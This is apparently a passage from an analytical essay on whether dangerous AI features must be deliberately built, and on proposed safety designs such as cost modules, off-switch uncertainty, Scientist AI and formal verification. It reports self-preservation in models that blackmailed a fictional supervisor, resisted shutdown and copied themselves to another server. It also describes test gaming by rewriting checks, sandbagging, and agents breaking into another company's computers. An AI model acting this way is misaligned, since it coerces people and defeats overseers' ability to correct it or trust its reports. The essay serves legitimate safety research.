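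| Understanding of its situation | An agent must know which computer it is using and what it may do there | Partly: some models notice when they are in a test | Only some of it, such as knowledge of how people test it |
| Ability to act in the world | People save more labour if the machine does the work itself | Yes on computers, much less in the physical world | Yes where people want only advice |
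| Access to resources | Money and computing power allow bigger jobs | Yes, mostly within limits that people set | Mostly, since few jobs need unlimited resources |
| Ability to copy itself | Many copies can share the work | In tests, under instruction and on easy targets | Builders can withhold permission, but the skill overlaps with ordinary programming |
| Resistance to correction | The machine should withstand thieves and tampering | In some test scenarios | Yes, as far as its rightful owners are concerned |

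A dangerous machine would need to be able to plan and to understand its situation, and customers buy agents for these abilities. It wouldn't need the ability to copy itself, which a builder can easily forbid.

Resistance to commands can even be useful. Hawkins told the podcast that his car follows his directions until he is about to hit something, and then ignores him and brakes. He used this example to show that a machine refuses an order only because someone built the refusal in. But it also shows that a sensible builder may want a machine that sometimes overrules its user, and would then have to specify when.

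Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. He compares it to a market for tables in which the cheapest wood is flammable. Nobody asks for flammable tables, but the demand for tables gives carpenters an incentive to make them from that wood. Similarly, the cheapest way to automate a wide range of jobs may be to train one general planner with a broad picture of the world and then adapt it to each job.

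Carlsmith is cautious about this because he thinks people have a poor record of predicting which human abilities a machine will need for a task. Self-driving cars, for example, work with little of the general understanding that one might have expected them to need. Translating text and classifying proteins don't seem to require planning, and Carlsmith would be substantially reassured if builders could get most of what they want from systems without goals. Companies have invested in agents since he wrote, which suggests that they expect customers to want more than such systems can offer.

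If Carlsmith is right about usefulness, premise 3 could be true and still offer little reassurance, because builders would add the features on purpose, for good commercial reasons. Premise 4 would then have to rest on constraining the builders.

### How training produces dispositions

Builders may also get features that they never decided on. The reason lies in how they make a language model. It begins as a network of billions of weights, which developers set at random. A training program shows it a passage of text, and the model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. (In practice these are often pieces of words.) The program then calculates an error,

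error = −log(probability the model gave to the word that actually came next).

If the model gave the right word a probability of 0.1, the error is about 2.3, and if it gave 0.5, the error is about 0.7. The program uses calculus to find which direction to change each weight to reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, a method called gradient descent. After training on enough text, the model can continue an argument or a love letter much as a person would, though no engineer wrote rules for doing either.

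Next comes further training, usually including reinforcement learning. In a simple version, each attempt at a task changes the weights by this rule:

change in weights = step size × (score − average score) × direction that makes the attempt more likely.

Attempts that score above average become more likely and the others less likely. The formula includes what the model did and how well it scored, but not why the model did it.

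Suppose a model is trained to repair faulty programs and is scored on how many automatic tests each program passes. In one attempt it fixes the fault, and in another it rewrites the tests so that the faulty program passes. Both attempts get full marks, so training makes both more likely. After thousands of such tasks, the model may be disposed to make careful repairs or to do whatever makes tests pass, and the developers can't tell which from the score alone. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* describes a more worrying version, in which a model knows enough about its situation to reason about the flaws in the feedback that trains it.

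A disposition of this kind isn't yet a final goal and may be only a habit. It starts to look like a goal if the model finds new ways to make the tests pass when someone blocks the old one. Companies write down how they want their models to behave, often at length. These documents affect a model through the examples and scores that people derive from them, rather than being executed like code.

Carlsmith suggests that a system trained only to predict text might also come to make plans internally, because planning helps with prediction, and that its designers might be unable to tell. He rightly gives this possibility less weight than usefulness, since it is harder to establish, but it still directly challenges the claim that someone must build the features in.

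### Grown or crafted

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude from facts like these that AI is "grown, not crafted". Engineers understand the process that adjusts the weights, but not the resulting weights. The book compares this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar meant energy. People then invented sweeteners with almost no calories. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a machine's preferences to be just as loosely related to the behaviour its developers rewarded.

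Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had argued nearly the opposite in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). Developers can read and change every number in a model, which nobody can do with a brain. They can also test the same model in thousands of situations, resetting it each time. Gradient descent adjusts every weight towards better performance, so Belrose and Pope expect it to turn any circuitry for a secret plot into something useful for the task. Most children turn out reasonably well even though parents and teachers have much cruder tools.

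*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) makes a related argument for the sceptics. People choose a model's objective and data. Even when models learn by playing against themselves, people define the space of possible solutions and the measure of success.

Designers choose the measure of success, but that doesn't mean they choose the result. AlphaGo's designers wanted it to win but didn't foresee its every move. Developers can also read a weight without knowing what it does. Gradient descent removes a hidden aim only if the aim lowers the score during training, so an aim that doesn't affect the score can stay. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison with evolution also has a weakness, because developers can examine their products and correct them with a purpose in mind, which evolution never did.

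Later evidence supports parts of both views. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave disturbing answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. Nobody had designed this disposition, and the researchers hadn't expected it. The effect disappeared when the examples instead showed a user requesting flawed code for a security class. The code was the same, so what the model learned depended on what the examples implied about whoever wrote it.

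But researchers at OpenAI, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), traced the effect to patterns inside the model, including one associated with a toxic character. They found that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore good behaviour. Belrose and Pope had this sort of control in mind, though the OpenAI researchers knew what they were looking for.

The AI Security Institute had more mixed results when it tried to detect models that deliberately underperform on tests. Detectors based on a model's internal activity worked well on small models but became less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The institute also searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests for models reasoning openly about underperforming. It found none, but acknowledged that its method could miss some.

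Developers have good control over behaviour they can measure, but much less over what a model will do in situations they haven't thought to test. So a dangerous feature can arise without anyone deliberately building it in. That doesn't mean training will produce the whole combination of dangerous features by accident, and none of these studies found a model that had it.

### The fossil-fuel companies

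LeCun claimed in the Facebook exchange that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell answered with climate change, which nobody designed as a threat but which many people consider an existential one or close to it. People created corporations, which Russell described as maximisers of a fixed objective, profit. In his account, the fossil-fuel companies foresaw global warming five decades ago and ran a campaign that outwitted everyone else, winning in practice despite losing the academic argument.

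If LeCun meant that someone has to intend the threat, climate change is a counterexample, at least for anyone who agrees that it is that serious. Earlier in the exchange, he had said that society's attempts to fix the values of corporations and governments occasionally fail, and that this was a much more immediate existential threat than AI. Presumably nobody intended those failures, so his own comments also count against the claim.

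The example is weaker evidence about machines. Corporations are made up of people with their own greed and ambition, so the objective alone may not explain the campaign. Millions of customers also bought the fuel. And although climate change is a vast harm, the oil companies don't rule humanity. Even before Russell brought up climate change, LeCun had said that the problems Russell described were problems of law and economics that had nothing to do with AI as such, and that people solve them by changing the incentives when bad effects appear.

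LeCun could instead make the weaker claim that someone has to choose the features that make a thing dangerous, even if they mean no harm. That fits the companies fairly well. Lawmakers allowed them to own property, pursue profit and outlive their founders, and had respectable reasons each time. But nobody had to write opposition to climate policy into a company's charter. According to Russell, companies opposed such policies because they were pursuing profit and the policies threatened it. Omohundro similarly expects a machine with an ordinary goal to start protecting itself.

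## Designs meant to keep capable machines safe

If customers want machines that plan, act and understand their situation, builders have to make those abilities safe by constraining them rather than leaving them out, so premise 4 depends on whether anyone knows how to do that. Researchers have proposed writing safeguards into the machine's objective, keeping the machine unsure of its objective, building machines with no aims of their own, and proving mathematically that a machine will stay within limits. Each approach suits some jobs, but builders can't yet rely on any of them to keep a very capable machine safe when it acts freely in the world.

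### Safeguards in the objective

LeCun told Russell in 2019 that simple terms in the objective would prevent the dangerous behaviour. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes a machine whose design has a place for such terms. When the machine plans, one module proposes a series of actions, a world model predicts the situations they would lead to, and a cost module scores how bad each situation is. The machine adjusts the series to lower the total score, carries out the first action or two, looks at the result and plans again. Engineers have long controlled machinery in much the same way, but LeCun's machine would learn its world model from experience.

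The cost of a situation *s* has two parts:

cost(*s*) = fixed cost(*s*) + trainable cost(*s*).

Builders write the fixed part. It includes rough equivalents of pain and hunger, such as overheating or a low battery, and it could include a kind of empathy, which would penalize the machine when people nearby are in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds violations of hard-coded rules. The trainable part, which LeCun calls the critic, learns to predict later penalties from the fixed part, so the machine doesn't have to simulate the distant future each time it plans.

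According to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*, LeCun said in 2025 that he would hardwire rules such as not running people over and not swinging an arm when people are nearby, especially while holding a kitchen knife. He puts submission to humans and empathy above these rules.

Suppose a kitchen robot chooses the plan with the lowest score, which is the number of seconds the plan takes, plus 100 if its path brings a knife within reach of a person. Crossing the room directly takes 10 seconds but passes the cook, so it scores 110. Waiting for the cook to move takes 25 seconds and scores 25, so the robot waits. It doesn't have to injure anyone to learn the rule, and an engineer can read and check it. A language model has no such built-in rule, because its developers' rules affect it only through training.

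### Brakes and clicks

LeCun compared safeguards to a car's brakes, which nobody would be stupid enough to leave out. But Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook exchange, told Rossi that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective. This specification problem makes safeguards different from brakes, because car designers knew what brakes had to do. The kitchen robot's designers have accounted for knives but not hot oil, so the robot can carry a full pan over the cook's head without penalty, and it will if that saves a second. They can add oil to the list, but they still have to think of the next hazard.

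Russell compared whatever the list omits to what economists call externalities, the harms that a company causes but doesn't pay for. He thought some were manageable, since people can measure and tax pollution. Changes in what people believe or want are much harder to price, and a machine that deals with people all day can cause many of them.

Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that aren't aligned with human values. Russell said people were doing it all the time, and his examples included social media software that maximises clicks. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years before their exchange, and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years before it. Russell thought this proved his point, because Facebook had given its platform the wrong objective. He said the platform wasn't especially smart but was powerful because it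 reached billions of people.

LeCun found the story unremarkable, since people correct laws and contracts the same way. He agreed that nobody can foresee every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, and concluded that objectives must be easy to update.

Russell has the stronger argument about competence, since capable engineers at LeCun's own company got the objective wrong. But they also changed it, so LeCun's defence now requires only that builders be able to rewrite a bad objective, even if they can't write a good one at the first attempt. For that, someone has to notice the fault and the machine has to accept the change.

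His 2022 design fits badly with this reply. LeCun writes that neither learning nor outside modification should be able to change the fixed part, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. But then nobody could add a rule about hot oil. The critic can change, but it mainly predicts the fixed cost, so it will miss whatever that cost omits. Another module can adjust each fixed rule's weight to suit the task, and builders would have to make sure that it never sets the knife rule's weight to zero.

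There are ways to fix an incomplete objective. LeCun mentions that a machine could infer an objective by watching experts, which would let teachers add what programmers forgot. Builders could also recall the robot and fit a new cost module. But a robot that plans by its present costs would also use them to judge the recall, and might rank it below staying in the kitchen.

### What would go in the fixed part

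Byrnes shares many of LeCun's assumptions about what an intelligent machine would look like, which makes his criticism more telling. In *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, he argues that nobody knows what code to put in the fixed part of LeCun's design. Some of the drives LeCun suggests would make the problem worse. A machine driven to avoid a low battery has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. Builders could leave out hunger and pain, but Byrnes thinks a machine may need curiosity to learn at all, and a curious machine has a reason not to depend on people for new experiences.

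Empathy is harder to specify than a rule about knives. LeCun describes it in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how a builder might implement it. People would label videos from the robot's camera for signs of joy, pain and praise. A network would learn to predict the labels, and the builders would then freeze the network and put it in the fixed part. If the robot strapped people to beds and kept them on heroin until they thanked it, the network might score this behavior very highly. Byrnes expects some failure of this kind, though not necessarily this one.

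The frozen network was trained on ordinary scenes, but it has to rate strange ones that the machine may bring about itself. Planning makes this worse. Suppose one plan in a thousand looks excellent only because the network rates it too highly. A machine that compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of finding such a plan, while one that compares 5,000 has a chance of more than 99%. The same safeguard can therefore work for a weak planner but fail for a strong one.

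Bengio had raised a related problem in 2019. LeCun suggested that if people could build an AI able to foil their attempts to set its objective, they could build an equally powerful AI to set the objective. He compared this second AI to the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, where one network makes fake pictures and the discriminator learns to spot them. Bengio answered that such discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the other network continues, the other network ends up making a single kind of picture that the discriminator accepts. An unchangeable cost module is similar to this discriminator because it doesn't learn either.

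LeCun's cost module would read the machine's own summary of a situation instead of raw video. That helps a little, because the summary might record that people are drugged as well as smiling, but someone would still have to write the rule that uses this information.

A defender can also point out that LeCun was sketching a vision and left many other details open, including exactly how to train the critic. Byrnes anticipates this reply. He writes that if someone proposed to breed a new intelligent species and gave a few sentences to whether it would care about us, we wouldn't treat that question as one more detail. He is right that the question is important, but nobody has built LeCun's machine yet, so there is still time to work on an answer.

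LeCun's company, AMI Labs, has now made the design its business plan. In June 2026 he told a conference in Paris that human-level machines are "not going to happen next year", according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). The company promises "controllable and safe" systems, The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence* reports. In Seoul in October he said that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, according to 박. In 2019 he had cited early jetliners that lost their wings as an example of the mistakes to expect from a new technology. Engineers can now calculate the load on a wing, but nobody has a comparable calculation for whether a cost function captures empathy.

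### A machine that isn't sure what people want

Russell thinks builders should stop trying to specify a machine's complete objective. He would have the machine aim to satisfy people's preferences as fully as possible, while remaining uncertain what those preferences are and treating people's behaviour as evidence. He argues that this uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off, since their decision to do so suggests it is doing something they don't want.

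*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action but doesn't know how much the action is worth to its owner. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the owner either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the robot is about to throw out a pile of old papers. There is a 60% chance that they are rubbish, in which case clearing them away is worth 10. There is a 40% chance that they are the only copy of the owner's novel, in which case throwing them out is worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. The expected values are:

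- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2
- waiting for an owner who never makes mistakes: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6
- waiting for an owner who gives the wrong answer one time in ten: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.1 × (−20) = 4.6

So the robot waits and keeps its switch, because the owner uses the switch to prevent outcomes that the robot is also trying to avoid. The coffee robot left its switch alone only if the builders made the penalty large enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a perfectly rational owner, this robot never gains by disabling the switch, and does strictly better by keeping it if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

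Besides being uncertain, the robot must treat its owner's choice as informed. If it treats that choice as random, it never does better by waiting for it than by deciding for itself whether to act or switch off.

### When the machine is nearly sure

The robot's reason to wait shrinks as it becomes more confident:

| Chance that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Wait for a faultless owner | Wait for an owner who errs one time in ten |
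|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | −2 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 7 | 9 | 7.9 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |

If the owner sometimes errs, the robot no longer has a reason to wait once it is about 95% confident. At 99%, it does clearly better by throwing the papers out without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think acting without asking is sometimes right. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off-switch.

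But a much more capable machine might estimate that adults make mistakes as often as toddlers do. The robot can also be confident and wrong. If it is 99% sure that the papers are rubbish when they are the novel, the owner loses the novel just when the switch was most needed.

Higher stakes make the robot more cautious, provided that it recognises them. If it counts the loss of the novel as −10,000 instead of −20, it keeps asking until it is about 99.99% sure. A machine that counted catastrophe as a very large loss would therefore keep asking for permission much longer, but it would still go ahead with a catastrophic plan if it had mistakenly judged the catastrophe to be almost impossible.

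Critics call this difficulty the problem of fully updated deference, a name that *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) cites from the website Arbital. Once a machine has learned all it can about what people want, it learns nothing new from their attempts to stop it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer the partial reply that even a robot knowing exactly what its owner wanted might lack some fact the owner has, such as which papers are the novel. This reply works for a household robot, but it gets weaker as machines come to know more than the people supervising them.

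Ryan Carey added in 2018 that builders can get the machine's starting beliefs wrong. If those beliefs assign zero probability to what people really want, no amount of evidence will lead the machine to it, and the machine may become confident in something else. Builders who adopt Russell's approach don't have to write a complete objective, but they do have to specify how people's behaviour relates to their wishes, which is hard because people are forgetful and inconsistent. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the mathematics to any pattern of beliefs and human error. This makes it easier to work out when a robot will defer, but it doesn't establish which pattern of error real people follow.

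The game also assumes that the robot can learn only from the owner's decision. If it had another source of information, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, the robot might disable its switch, look through the papers itself and then decide. They planned to study games with many moves next, which would be closer to the situation of a machine that works for weeks.

### Building corrigibility in directly

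Builders could also try to make corrigibility part of a machine's objective, whatever else the machine is uncertain about. In 2015, Nate Soares and colleagues looked for an addition to the objective that would make a machine let people switch it off without otherwise changing its behavior.

One design compensates the machine for being switched off. If the coffee robot expects to score 1 by continuing, its builders can give it a score of 1 when someone switches it off, so that it has no reason to resist. With compensation of 0.9 it would gain a little by resisting, and with 1.1 it would gain by provoking its owner into using the switch. The builders would have to adjust the compensation whenever the robot's expectations change.

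Even with perfect compensation, the robot is only indifferent to being switched off, so it has no reason to protect the switch or to tell anyone if the switch breaks. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that Soares's group achieved indifference at best, whereas in their own game the robot's uncertainty gives it a positive reason to keep the switch working.

In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied the narrower problem that a machine may learn to work around interruptions if people repeatedly interrupt it during training. They found conditions under which some learning methods eventually learn the same behaviour as they would have without interruptions. However, their result doesn't give a machine that already plans ahead a reason to accept being interrupted.

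Today's language models don't have an explicit list of possible human wishes with a probability for each, so builders can't directly increase a model's uncertainty about what people want. They can train a model to ask before it deletes files, and it may do so reliably, but this is a learned habit and none of the theorems apply to it.

### Machines that answer instead of acting

If the danger comes from machines that pursue goals, builders might get most of the benefits from machines that don't. The engineer Eric Drexler developed one version of this idea in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), where he imagined a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded job with limited time and resources. One might design a chip, another test the design, and a third write the manual. Others could help build new services. Together they could do what people expect of a superintelligence, without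 any single system having long-term plans of its own.

Bengio's version is closer to a scientist who never leaves the library. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call it Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that might explain the data, and a second component answers questions by weighing those theories:

P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(theory given the data) × P(answer given the theory).

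Suppose one theory, with a probability of 0.7, implies that a new drug has a 1% chance of damaging the liver, and another, with a probability of 0.3, implies a 20% chance. The system calculates the risk as 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. A system that used only the more likely theory would put the risk at 1%, which is dangerously low if the other theory is right.

Scientist AI would also treat human writing differently from a language model, which learns to continue what people write, including their lies. It would treat a claim as something a person wrote for some reason, and look for the best explanation. Bengio and colleagues expect it to become more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and more computing brings it closer. But with finite computing power, it could come close to that solution on familiar questions while remaining far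 from it on unfamiliar ones.

An answer can also change the world. If the system predicts a bank's collapse, customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true. Bengio and colleagues propose asking it what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or has no influence. This works well for questions about molecules, which don't react to forecasts, but less well for a finance minister who needs to know what will happen after the forecast is announced.

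The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued against such proposals in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He expected systems that act to outperform systems that only advise, partly because a person who has to approve every step slows the work down. In stock trading, for example, the price has moved before the person has read the advice. An agent can also become better at thinking, because it can choose which data to learn from, which experiments to run and which calculations are worth the effort. If Gwern is right, a builder who prevents a system from acting makes it less intelligent as well as less convenient. Byrnes came to a similar view when he gave up on machines that only answer questions.

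Bengio and colleagues argue that science doesn't need agents. They think a system can design good experiments by calculating which results would best distinguish between its theories, without aiming for any particular outcome. Nobody has yet shown how much of science can be done this way. A chemist would still have to run the experiments the system recommends, and a laboratory that lets a machine run a hundred overnight will learn faster. Someone could also ask Scientist AI which action is most likely to make money, carry out the answer and ask again. A short program could automate this loop, and Scientist AI would then be part of an agent.

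The market has favoured agents so far. Customers now give general-purpose systems week-long software projects, although Drexler can point out that a project with a deadline and a budget is still a bounded job. Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in 2025 to develop his alternative, Scientist AI, but he doesn't count on agents going away. One planned use of Scientist AI is to guard them. It would estimate the probability that an agent's next action causes harm, and block the action if that probability is too high.

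A guard is easier to sell than a replacement, because the customer keeps the agent. But someone has to define harm, which brings back part of the specification problem, and decide how much risk to allow. If the guard allows any action with less than a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, the total risk could still reach about 1% a day. The guard would have to assess whole plans, including those whose steps all look harmless.

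### Proofs about machines

Aircraft software and some microchips come with mathematical proofs that they meet certain requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Bengio and Russell co-wrote, proposes extending this to AI. Builders would need a world model that describes how the machine affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that checks whether the machine meets the specification in the modelled world. The result might be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure.

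For example, suppose a factory robot's arm moves at 2 metres a second and stops within 0.3 seconds of sensing a person. The arm can travel 0.6 metres in that time, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres a second covers another 0.48. If the arm starts to stop whenever anyone comes within 1.08 metres, it can't hit them while it is moving.

The proof holds as long as the model is right, and the model assumes that people walk. Someone running at 8 metres a second covers 2.4 metres before the arm stops. To allow for runners, the builders have to increase the distance to 3 metres, and in a busy workshop the arm might then hardly ever move. Under the proposal, builders should be this cautious wherever they can, making the model allow for more than is likely to happen.

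The world model needs only enough detail for the specification and the setting, so the factory robot's model can ignore the weather. This is a good reply to the objection that nobody can model the whole world. It is less helpful for a machine that advises a government or negotiates contracts, because the relevant part of its surroundings is people. No equation describes how easily a minister can be persuaded, and a model that allowed for every possible reaction would rule out almost everything the machine could do.

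Builders might let machines learn their world models. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent build a simplified symbolic version of its model as it learns, so that a verifier can reason about it. It cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how much such a simplified version differs from the learned model. A verifier could then allow for the difference, but the learned model may itself be inaccurate about the world.

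Yu (October 2026) reviews 163 works in *Towards Safe World Models* and concludes that we can't infer a machine's safety from predictive accuracy alone. Errors can also enter through the sensors, the memory, the scoring of plans or their execution, and they can persist when the machine updates itself. A model may be right 99.9% of the time and still mislead a planner that searches for the cases where a mistake makes a plan look good. The same objection applies to LeCun's machine, which depends on its world model for every decision.

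The verifier is now the most promising part of Bengio and Russell's proposal. Since a machine wrote a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the labour of writing proofs is no longer the obstacle it was when they made the proposal. But people could confirm that the proof was about the right statement only because mathematicians agree on what the hypothesis is, and there is no agreed definition of harm to humanity.

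### What builders would give up

LeCun's safeguards would reduce a machine's usefulness the least. The kitchen robot loses 15 seconds when the cook is in the way and otherwise works at full speed. Uncertainty reduces usefulness more. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most valuable when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If the builders make it less sure than the evidence warrants, it becomes more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

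| Design | What it gives up | What builders still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the objective | Plans that break a rule | Rules that hold in situations nobody listed |
| Uncertainty about the objective | Time spent asking, and some value if the machine is too unsure | Sound starting beliefs and a realistic account of human error |
| Services or Scientist AI | Speed, and perhaps some ability to learn | How to keep people from turning the system into an agent |
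| Mathematical guarantees | Jobs in surroundings that nobody can model | A usable model of people and a definition of harm |

Builders have the least to give up when a machine's job is already narrow. A translation service doesn't need to make long-term plans, and a factory arm doesn't need to understand politics. Premise 4 is already quite plausible for such machines. It is weakest for a general agent that runs a company or a research programme, where a mistake would also matter most.

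Builders could combine the designs, for instance by having Scientist AI check the plans of an agent that is uncertain what people want. If three safeguards each miss one dangerous plan in ten, and they fail independently, only one dangerous plan in a thousand gets past all three. But if all three learned from the same data, they may miss the same plans, and in the worst case the combination still misses one in ten.

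Companies currently rely on simpler methods. They train models further to refuse dangerous requests, use other models as filters and run risky tests in isolated environments. LeCun thinks that this year's incidents with rogue agents were "totally preventable" and that many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). If he is right, builders failed to use safeguards they already knew how to make. That supports his view that the safeguards exist, but it counts against the part of premise 4 that says competent builders will use them.

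## What experiments and incidents show

For years the two sides argued mostly about imaginary machines, such as Russell's coffee robot. Since 2025, researchers have put real models in situations where they could resist people, and in July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's computers without being told to. Well-funded laboratories built nearly all of these systems, so the systems' behaviour tests premise 3, that dangerous features appear only if someone builds them in, and premise 4, that competent builders will leave such features out or constrain them.

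### Blackmail in a fictional company

When Anthropic released Claude 4 in May 2025, it described an experiment in which the model could read a fictional company's emails. Claude could infer from them that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, as Thorstad recounts in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026).

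A month later, Aengus Lynch and colleagues published Anthropic's larger study of what they called agentic misalignment. They put 16 models from several developers into similar scenarios. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

In the main version, the instructions gave the model a goal that clashed with the company's new plans. Lynch and colleagues also tried a version with no explicit goal, in which the emails said that the replacement model would have the same priorities. Most models blackmailed the supervisor anyway. Some reasoned that they had served the company well, so replacing them must be a mistake. Others distrusted the emails, and a few wrote that self-preservation was critical. Lynch and colleagues suspected a mixture of causes but couldn't say how much each contributed.

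No developer builds in a disposition to blackmail people, so the study counts against the strict reading of premise 3. But the rates are weak evidence of how often a model would do this in a real office. The scenario put a secret affair next to an imminent shutdown, and a model trained on thousands of thrillers may have been following a familiar plot.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how AI systems might escape control, ran a simpler test. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

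He doesn't find this surprising, because the models had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt it. When Schlatter and colleagues added an instruction to accept shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. They got Grok 4 down to 2% by telling it that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who study the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, thought the instructions were ambiguous. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept shutdown, and it couldn't do both. They built their own version of the test and ran it 1,000 times with Gemini 2.5 Pro for each set of instructions:

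| Instructions to the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (a shutdown notice arrives midway) | 7% |
| The same, with advance warning that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over the problems, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown notice arrives only at the end) | 100% |

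The first figure makes the behavior look worse than it was. Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, even if the model was only trying to save its work. Gemini's written reasoning also included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini complied in every run too.

These results fit the coffee robot example well. In the last row of the table, the models have finished their task and don't resist shutdown, as LeCun said of a robot that had delivered its coffee. The instruction that shutdown comes first works like the penalty *c*. The first version of that instruction was too weak for Grok 4, but a stronger one almost stopped it from resisting. The results support both Russell's claim that a task alone can give a system a reason to resist and LeCun's claim that a simple safeguard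 can remove that reason.

But shutdown is the one danger that everyone in the field has already thought of. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than their own in their test. A builder who relies on instructions still faces the specification problem and also has to find wording that works.

Thorstad accepts that future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that this gives us much reason to expect resistance when a system's actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. The maths test was a single study of a single task with nothing harmful at stake, and once the instructions mentioned shutdown, one of the thirteen models accounted for most of the resistance. He is right not to generalise from maths problems to catastrophe. For the same reason, a model's perfect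 compliance on maths problems is weak evidence that it would comply when the stakes were high.

### The lesson of the talking apes

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, compare this kind of research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Washoe, a chimpanzee, learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without knowing it, and that one of Nim's longest sentences, at 16 signs, repeatedly asked for an orange.

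Summerfield and his co-authors, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, find similar faults in research on "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They criticise researchers for relying on anecdotes, omitting control conditions, and describing models in words that assume a mind. They also think researchers should separate what a model can do from what it tends to do. If a model deliberately fails a test because its instructions tell it to, that shows it can do so, but not whether it would do so unprompted.

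People could read the shutdown results as a survival instinct until the DeepMind reanalysis added a control condition, which left little support for that reading. A member of Palisade's team has since agreed with Nanda that the behaviour came largely from something like a drive to finish the task.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming is possible in principle, for reasons such as faulty objectives and motives copied from human writing. But they conclude that the research up to mid-2025 was too weak to support strong claims either way.

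The comparison with apes also fits some questions better than others. Nim's signs were interesting only if he meant something by them, but if an agent deletes a company's records, they are gone whatever the agent meant. We still need to know why it deleted them to predict what it will do next, and better experiments would help most with that.

### Who supplied the goal

In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told an audience in London about a chatbot that learned it was about to be replaced and copied itself to another server. He took this as a sign that it really didn't want to be shut down. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, published in April 2026, examined the transcripts of such an experiment by Apollo Research. The researchers had told the model to advance renewable energy at all costs and had said that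 nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email that explained both that the company was abandoning this goal and how the model could copy itself.

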